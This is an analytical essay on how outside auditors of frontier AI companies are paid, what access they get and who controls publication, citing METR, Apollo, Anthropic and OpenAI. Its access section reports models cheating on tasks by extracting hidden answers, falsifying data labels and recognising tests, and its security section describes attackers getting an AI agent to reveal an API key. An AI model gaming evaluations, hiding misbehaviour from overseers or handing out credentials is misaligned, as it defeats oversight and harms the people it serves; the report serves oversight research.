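With so few auditors, random assignment may send a company someone who lacks the right skills. A team that is good at biological risks may know little about how companies protect a model from theft. A regulator could draw at random from only the auditors qualified for each subject, but some subjects may have only one. Changing auditors often would also waste what they had learned about each company. Gujarat's auditors needed three days a year at a plant, whereas an AI auditor may need months to learn how a company works.

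Even an assigned AI auditor depends on the company's cooperation. An auditor in Gujarat could take a sample from a drain and send it to a laboratory, but an AI auditor needs someone inside the company to explain its systems and find the relevant records. Even if the company can't dismiss the auditor, it can be slow to answer questions. The auditor may also hope to win consulting work from the company later, so the assignment would have to come with a ban on it.

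Repeat checks would be harder still to apply to AI. The dust in chimney smoke can be measured again to check whether the first reading was honest. A second audit team could likewise repeat some tests of what an AI model can do, if the company kept the same version. But the most important part of an AI audit is often a judgement, such as whether the safeguards are good enough, and no measurement can show whether that judgement is right. Two honest experts might disagree, so a bonus for agreement could reward auditors for giving the verdict they expect others to give.

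However, checking costs less in total when there are few audits. If an auditor produced two reports a year and each had a 20% chance of being checked, the first check would come after two and a half years on average. Checks that rare would not expose a pattern of leniency, but a regulator supervising perhaps a dozen audits a year could have a second team review all of them.

Gujarat's power to punish polluters is harder to copy. Its regulator could close a plant, and plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. The US federal government has no comparable power over an AI model, so honest audits would affect companies less there than they did in Gujarat. Paying and assigning auditors centrally would still remove their main reason to soften their findings.

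### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, show how the auditee-pays model can affect ratings in a market dominated by a few large clients. Investors bought the grades by subscription until the agencies began charging the companies that issued the debt, Moody's in 1970 and its rival Standard & Poor's in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared how the two had rated the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's did so too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

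By the 2000s, the agencies earned much of their income from rating securities that banks assembled from thousands of home loans. A bank could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. In 2008, Securities and Exchange Commission staff investigating the agencies found a message in which an analyst joked that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it." The staff also found that a dozen banks accounted for about 80% of the deals they sampled, so an agency that annoyed one bank risked losing many future fees.

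Of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006, 83% were later downgraded, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to study the crash.

Conflicts of interest explain only part of this failure. The agencies' models understated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and many investors who had no fees to protect made the same mistake. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest money also played a part. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that, in one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency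 seemed to have more business at stake, as the condition predicts.

Attempts at reform mostly left the agencies' incentives unchanged. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to agree to charge banks upfront, so they would earn something even if the bank took its deal elsewhere. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to have a board assign agencies to deals, which would have brought *q* close to zero. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and issuers still choose who rates them.

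### How METR pays for its work

METR avoids the auditee-pays model almost entirely. Its listed donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as The Pew Charitable Trusts, and the UK AI Security Institute, itself a watchdog. METR refuses money from AI companies, and it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The second rule prevents a company's wealthy staff from donating in its place.

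In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is about seven times the yearly budget of the American government's testing centre, though the comparison is inexact because METR may spend the money over several years.

The rule on donations covers employees but doesn't mention investors. METR receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Another donor, Schmidt Sciences, was founded by Wendy Schmidt and her husband Eric, a former chief executive of Google. There is no sign that either has influenced METR's findings, and METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove. Many of the people with the means and interest to fund AI oversight made money from technology companies, so banning them all would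 leave METR with far fewer donors.

Companies charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text, but give METR large numbers of tokens free. Attackers who stole a key to METR's account with one developer used up free credits with a commercial value of about $600,000 over three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, a hostile blog post, argues that nobody noticed the loss because nobody was paying for the tokens.

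According to the same post, the tokens METR used in its investigation at OpenAI were worth $400,000 and were also free. That would be less than 1% of METR's new funding commitments, so METR could pay for such an investigation itself if a company were unwilling to provide free credits. Its dependence on companies for access is more serious, because it can't buy that access.

Skilled people are a larger expense. METR has advertised an incident investigator post at $402,048 to $578,583 a year, according to flyingpenguin. At the middle of that range, five investigators would earn about $610,000 in three months. With $400,000 of tokens, the investigation would cost roughly $1 million before rent, management and legal advice. This is only an illustration, since team size and duration will vary a lot. But it suggests that money need not stop anyone from investigating a serious incident at a frontier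 AI company, though a permanent team at each company would cost much more.

Donors can also push a watchdog towards alarm. People who give money to study catastrophic risk may lose interest in an organisation that keeps finding little of it. METR has nevertheless agreed in print with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from some of Anthropic's models was low. Donors may distort a watchdog's choice of subjects more than its findings. METR concentrates on the risk of losing control of AI, which many of its donors care about, and a watchdog for discrimination in hiring software would have to find different donors.

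### Anthropic and Accenture

The biggest plan for commercial evaluation so far follows the auditee-pays model. In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The work includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment, which is roughly whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended.

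Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, though this is weaker than a binding promise. The $2 billion in the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) is the sum of the two plans, not Accenture's fee. Fees for commercial AI audits are generally hard to compare because most contracts are private.

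Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, but said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist for this purpose (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The lack of such sources is a fair excuse for a first contract. It would become less convincing if the same arrangement were still in place in several years, since Anthropic could help create a pool. A single company can also give up some control over its payments without waiting for the government, as Meta did when it put money it can't take back into a trust for its Oversight Board.

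If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, which is a generous assumption, a 10% profit margin would earn Accenture $100 million over five years. If a frank report carried an even chance of losing the contract, the expected loss would be $50 million. With a 5% chance that a dishonest report would be detected, the scandal would have to cost Accenture at least $1 billion to outweigh that loss. A scandal could plausibly cost that much for a firm with about $70 billion in annual revenue, so on these invented figures Accenture as a whole has a reasonable incentive to be honest. The managers who run the contract may see it differently, as with Andersen and Enron, because their own careers depend on this client.

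The fees may matter less than Accenture's other business with Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. If its evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they would be criticising a product that their colleagues use every day and may have recommended to clients. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's heavy use of Claude Code seems to conflict with the requirement for operational independence, unless it could switch to a rival's tool fairly easily. Accenture also has some leverage over Anthropic, which wouldn't want to lose such a large customer.

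### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues want the field to explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, though every alternative to company funding makes the watchdog dependent on someone else.

| Who pays | New dependence | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies, through a compulsory levy | The industry as a whole, which bargains over the levy and what it gets in return | A formula in law that companies cannot renegotiate |
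| Companies and others, through a voluntary pool | The largest contributors and the people who run the pool | Irrevocable payments for several years, and managers from outside the industry |
| The state | Ministers and legislators | A budget fixed for several years |
| Philanthropists | The donors' interests and fortunes | Many donors, none of them indispensable |
| Insurers | What the insurance policies cover | Laws that make companies liable for more of the harm they cause |

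It can be safe for companies to fund a watchdog if a levy requires them to pay. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is funded by fees from financial firms. A single firm that dislikes an inspector can't stop paying.

The industry as a whole can still bargain. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for reviewing new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The agency disputed some of the data, and the researchers published corrections but stood by the main result. The fees also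 paid for more reviewers, which got useful drugs to patients sooner. AI companies could strike a similar bargain over a levy, paying for more testers in exchange for a promise that no test will delay a release by more than a few weeks.

A voluntary pool needs no legislation, so companies could start one quickly. The AI Safety Fund is a small precedent, announced in 2023 by the Frontier Model Forum's founders and several philanthropists with more than $10 million for research. A pool for auditing would have to be much larger and would have to assign the auditors. If five companies contributed equally, any one of them could cut the budget by a fifth by leaving, and a company that never joined would avoid the cost and possibly the audits.

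With state money, a government can pay to examine a company that refuses to contribute. But state funding also exposes a watchdog to political control, as the American testing centre's experience has clearly shown. It can also be too small. At the pay METR advertises for investigators, the centre's whole $10 million budget would cover about 20 salaries.

Philanthropic funding can disappear suddenly. The Alignment Research Center, METR's parent organisation, had received $1.25 million from the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the center announced that it would return the money because the funds morally belonged to the exchange's customers and creditors. METR now has many donors, so it could probably survive losing any one of them.

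Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, since they pay out if an auditor misses something. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results, including bad ones. For AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and that public buyers require frontier AI companies to have explicit cover. The AI Underwriting Company, where two of the paper's co-authors work, would benefit from these measures. The reasoning is sound for losses that insurers would have to cover, but an insurer that has capped its payout at $500 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident does $1 billion or $100 billion of damage. It would therefore pay for audits of ordinary failures more readily than for work on the catastrophes that worry METR's donors.

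A levy with central assignment looks like the best long-term choice for routine audits because it is closest to what worked in Gujarat. It would need a law, though, and the companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors. In the meantime, they could get part of the same effect by hiring an auditor for a fixed term of several years, paying in advance and giving up the right to end the contract early except for misconduct. Brundage and colleagues also call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. If a company agreed to publish its reasons whenever it replaced an auditor, it would find it harder to quietly punish one for a frank report.

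## What the watchdog is allowed to see

Even an auditor with no financial reason to please a company can report only on what it sees. The European Commission can demand access to a model, but most outside examiners have to negotiate access with the company. Their access ranges from using the product that anyone can buy to working in the company's office, and the phrase "independently tested" can describe testing at any of these levels.

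### Testing the model

When the public product refuses a dangerous request, testers who can use only that product can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the company's safeguards are hiding it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that limits on how many queries a customer may send can leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics. These testers also can't find dangers until the product is already available to customers.

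Before release, a company can instead give testers an interface to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, with the content filters switched off. This lets testers estimate the most help the model could give an attacker. One success is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but repeated failures are weaker evidence that it lacks one, since better prompts or tools might have revealed it.

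Testers learn more if they can also read the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning text it writes before answering, which companies often hide from customers. This text can show whether a model failed at a task or chose not to try. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had both an unrestricted version and the raw reasoning. It wanted to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

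METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust, but a tester who saw only which tasks succeeded could have reported the highest one in good faith.

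Reasoning text is less useful when a model treats its task as a possible test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, asked whether it was in an evaluation, wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo had access to Astra for three days and could see its reasoning on two of them. It concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

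Access to a model's internals could help with this problem. Charnock and colleagues use three common terms for how much of the model testers can examine:

- Black-box access lets them send queries and read the answers, sometimes with the reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability that the model gave to each possible next word.
- White-box access covers everything, including the activations (the numbers the model computes as it works) and the ability to train the model further.

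A tester who can see the probabilities can tell that a model came close to a dangerous answer even if it gave a harmless one. Researchers can also use the activations to look for signs that the model has recognised a test without mentioning it in writing. Apollo argues in *All Governances Papers* that test-aware models make this deeper access necessary. But researchers still only partly understand these internal signals, so finding nothing suspicious doesn't prove that a model is safe.

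### Looking inside the company

All of these tests examine a model at one moment, while training records show how it developed. Examiners can check whether training rewarded the model for deceiving people, and can test "checkpoints", the versions the company saved during training. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

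METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows another reason to want these records. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection. METR wrote that ruling this out requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

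Internal documents, such as incident reports and safety arguments, show what the company knew and how it made decisions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted versions of its draft report, so METR could judge whether the public version left out anything important. But if the company chooses which documents to hand over, an examiner can't conclude that the set is complete.

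Interviews help examiners find out what to ask for. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of employees in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer may mention that nobody follows a written procedure, or that a worrying test result never reached the final report. These remarks can be mistaken or unfair, so examiners have to check them against records.

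A continuous presence lets examiners follow decisions as staff make them. A company can prepare for a two-day visit, but keeping up a performance for months would be much harder. Presence also keeps findings current. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

Even examiners with this much access can't learn what the company itself doesn't know. After its October assessment at Anthropic, METR reported that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

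These kinds of access don't always come in this order. A tester may have a model's weights and know nothing about its training, while an auditor may read board papers without querying the model.

### Grades for audits and grades for access

Brundage and colleagues want each audit to carry a grade, its AI Assurance Level (AAL), so that readers know how much the auditor took on trust. There are four:

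- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. The paper calls this the peak of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. This is the recommended near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.
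- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted. The paper judged this level not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the conclusion. This isn't feasible yet either.

The top level is so hard to reach because an auditor would have to rule out things it has never seen. The company might have trained a second model in another data centre, or submitted a tamer version for testing than the one its staff use. The paper recommends research and early pilots to make the two highest levels possible.

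Charnock and colleagues address a narrower problem. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but the Code doesn't explain what evaluators should get in each case. The paper proposes three access levels to match:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Term in the Code | When it might be suitable |
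| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

The match is the paper's own reading of the Code. Under that reading, a company could give evaluators the least access in the table and still say that it had followed best practice.

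Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood worked on both papers, but the scales measure different things. An access level describes what a company gives to people who test a model for dangerous abilities, and the company can promise it in advance. An assurance level describes how far readers can trust a conclusion, which is often about the whole company, so it also depends on what the auditor verified.

### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

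In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). On 12 September Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI, as *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts.

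Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. Its six members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic also uses Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

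OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two were Apollo and METR. The others were Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

| Evaluator | Team and duration | What it can examine | Main limits |
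| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October, under a pledge of ongoing access | Internal tools and systems | Anthropic can redact some sensitive findings |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems | Substantive talks only with pre-approved staff, unless OpenAI is told |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A group of interpretability researchers | Model internals, particularly during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
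| METR at OpenAI | A first phase on a single training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Other training runs fall outside the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts, safety arguments | OpenAI approves the staff and any further access |

Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice.

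METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. METR can set its own priorities within that run, so it can follow up surprises without asking for a new agreement. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than a watchdog's. It will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and its findings are meant mainly for them, though it will publish some of what it learns.

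Transluce's terms are the clearest because it published them in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work in OpenAI's offices and examine whether the company's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. They can use some of their own tools and ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can also take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

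### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

Several safety researchers think it has not. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging service where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which may well deter worried employees from coming forward.

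OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's "most sensitive tools and models".

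Ahmad's description may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the pledge has been met. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo argued in September that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and it calls its November agreement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible groups when nobody forced it to, and he thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord. But he concludes that they fall short of what Altman promised, and notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the promise.

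On the published terms, OpenAI hasn't yet kept this commitment. The pilots could still produce important findings, since METR may not need the company's chat messages to learn how a model behaved during one training run. Staff messages also contain personal matters and trade secrets unrelated to safety, so some restriction is reasonable. But an evaluator limited to a fixed list of records and people will probably miss problems that nobody anticipated when drawing up the list. Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence.

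### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, because some regulators station supervisors inside banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. By law, the examiners can inspect all of a bank's affairs, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. Banks help fund the agency through fees but can't choose or remove their examiners.

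Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He wrote in September, before METR's access began, and the access has since proved useful, but his point about authority still holds. The difference in numbers from bank supervision is also large. In June 2012 Thomas Curry, the head of the banking agency, told the Senate that about 65 examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase alone. But a bank has far more branches and customers to examine than an AI company does, so six people may be able to cover more of Anthropic than they could of JPMorgan.

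JPMorgan's regulator had 65 examiners with legal powers at the bank, and they still missed a great deal. In 2012 the bank lost more than $6 billion on its London office's trades in credit derivatives, which are bets on whether borrowers will repay. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a Senate subcommittee report, found that the bank had not told the regulator when the portfolio grew more than tenfold in 2011, and had left data about it out of standard reports. The examiners had not pressed for the missing data. An AI company could similarly leave a risky project out of the records it shows its embedded evaluators, who would have to notice the gap themselves.

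### Too few days, queries and computers

Generous access is of little use if it lasts only a few days. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators usually get days rather than weeks. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, for instance, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With more than 20 working days, evaluators could design tests for the specific model, fix faulty ones and repeat those with doubtful results. A mistake in a test would also be less likely to make them overstate a danger.

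Late changes to a model make the shortage worse. The British institute could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after OpenAI tried to fix a problem with them, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. That may be true, but the public had to rely on the company's account of the version it released.

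Evaluators can respond by refusing to give a verdict, as Apollo did in February 2026 when it declined to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If the company publishes it, a refusal like this is more informative than a cautious paragraph that readers could mistake for approval.

Caps on usage create a similar problem, because a tester may need thousands of attempts to find a rare failure. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a tester limited to 100 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Long tasks also use a lot of computing power, which a small nonprofit could struggle to pay for. OpenAI will cover these costs for Transluce's pilot, but this also gives the company control over the computing power the evaluators need.

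Companies can also reasonably complain that a longer evaluation occupies the engineers who support it and can delay a product. Embedded teams could ease this conflict by testing checkpoints during training, so less of the work falls in the last week before release.

### Why companies worry about security

A company that lets outsiders examine a model gives attackers more people and computers to target. If thieves copied the model's weights, they could run it without safeguards, and the company couldn't take it back. Even much shallower access carries risks. Charnock and colleagues note that testers can use the probabilities of a model's next words to work out details of its design, such as its size. A malicious tester could use an unrestricted model for a cyberattack. Honest evaluators who work with several companies may accidentally carry know-how from one to another. This concern applies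 to METR now that it examines both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sorted these dangers into seven categories with the help of 39 experts. They work with the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and had support from Google. Their categories are:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
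- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen or misused login credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended.

The report rates how serious each danger is for six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure, so that companies and evaluators can choose suitable precautions. Someone who only sends queries doesn't need the same controls as someone who handles weights. The precautions follow ordinary security principles, which include giving people only the access their task requires, ending it on a set date, and planning as though an attacker has already got in.

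This is a better answer to the security problem than refusing access. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. AI companies also trust their own employees with such information. But they can fairly ask an evaluator to meet the standards they set for those employees.

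### How METR keeps secrets, and two attacks on it

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within METR. When a company gives it an unreleased model, staff refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's output. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR's confidentiality policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as calendar entries on a meeting-room display or bets on public prediction markets. METR's computers run only approved software, and outside experts help test its defences.

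METR described these measures in February 2026. In March, attackers stole a key and used it to run up about $600,000 of free model usage. METR (2026) explained in August how the theft happened. A researcher had put AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page in an app written largely by AI. A fault in the app silently switched off the login, and the attackers asked one of the agents to reveal the key. METR took three weeks to stop the misuse, partly because its normal work involves heavy usage and many error messages.

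Keeping secrets separate limited the damage. The researcher had no access to sensitive information, and the key worked only for models that were already public.

The second incident, in May, came closer to exposing companies' secrets. Attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. During the same period, a tool on METR's website had a bug that could have let outsiders read unpublished data. The database behind it was supposed to contain no sensitive material, but METR had accidentally included some. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the same tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or taken any private data.

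METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public services onto separate systems and added alerts for unusual usage. It deserves credit for publishing a detailed account of its own mistakes. But the incidents support the companies' argument. A watchdog that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, and a small nonprofit will struggle to defend itself as well as a frontier AI company can.

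On-site work with company hardware avoids part of this problem, because the most sensitive evidence can stay on the company's systems. But the company may be able to record which files the evaluators open and what they search for. The European Commission can order a company to switch off such logging, while an evaluator without legal powers has to negotiate for this.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, since a company that knows them could train its model to pass. MLCommons, an industry consortium, therefore runs its AILuminate safety benchmark privately and keeps some prompts in reserve, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In a post about this work, three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Cryptographic tools can also let an evaluator analyse a model or its training data without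 either side revealing its secrets to the other. Charnock and colleagues expect these tools will need to become more efficient and easier to run before companies can rely on them for large evaluations.

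## Who decides what is published

An outside examiner who has seen a company's secrets usually needs the company's agreement before publishing anything about them. Their contract sets out how much control the company has over publication, mainly through six terms, so two examiners with the same access may be able to tell the public very different amounts.

| Term | The version that suits the company | The version that tells the public most |
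| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | The company signs off the whole report | The company gets a copy shortly before publication, for information only |
| Redaction | The company can remove anything non-public | The company can remove only agreed kinds of secret |
| Mentioning redactions | The examiner must keep quiet about them | The examiner marks each one and explains whether it mattered |
| Deadlines | The company responds when it likes | The report comes out on a fixed date unless the company objects in time |
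| Leaving | The company can withdraw without anyone knowing it took part | The examiner names every company that started |
| Regulators | The examiner owes the company secrecy towards everyone | The examiner may show a regulator the full report |

A company can bury a finding even if not all six terms are in its favour. If it may remove only trade secrets but has no deadline, it can argue over each paragraph until it has replaced the model. If it can remove the evidence but not change the conclusions, readers can't check whether those conclusions are right.

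The contract term on regulators matters when an examiner finds something dangerous and the company blocks publication. Under Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, a financial auditor who finds a probable illegal act that materially affects a listed company's accounts must tell the board if managers don't put it right. The board then has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the commission its own report, and can't be sued privately over what that report says. American law gives AI evaluators no comparable duty, so they depend on whatever exception their contract makes.

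### How METR's terms changed

METR's contracts have varied widely in what they allow it to publish. A non-disclosure agreement covered everything in its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. Under some later arrangements, METR could publish its report only after the company had reviewed and approved it.

In October 2025 Anthropic tried a more open approach to a report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own, against its developers' wishes, helps to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic showed METR the full text and asked it to comment publicly on the planned cuts. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were convincing, whether the cuts struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any of them affected METR's own disagreements with the report. It found the cuts small and justified. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where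 it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that nothing else was missing.

METR also got Anthropic to tell readers more. Anthropic had cut the information it used to rule out dramatic differences in ability between certain models, and METR recommended including a summary in its place. The final version disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the newer model. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep the estimate itself private.

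The exchange before publication also changed the criticism that readers saw. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the issues. Fixing mistakes is better than publishing them, but it may lead readers to overrate how well the company reasons when nobody is checking. METR disclosed the numbers, so readers could allow for this. For a later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published two dated versions of its review and explained how they differed.

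A company can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of a report rather than redacting it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a survey of model use, but only summarized the results. Anthropic hadn't asked for comments on any specific redactions, and METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A right to disclose redactions therefore doesn't help much with evidence the company never included.

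METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was the first major departure from requiring company approval for publication. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company approved which of its non-public facts METR could use. METR then wrote the public report without needing anyone's consent. As a courtesy, it sent the companies a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits in response to their comments.

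The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, though a customer or legislator might want them.

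The companies could also drop out silently. Four companies appear in the report, but outsiders can't tell whether a fifth started and dropped out.

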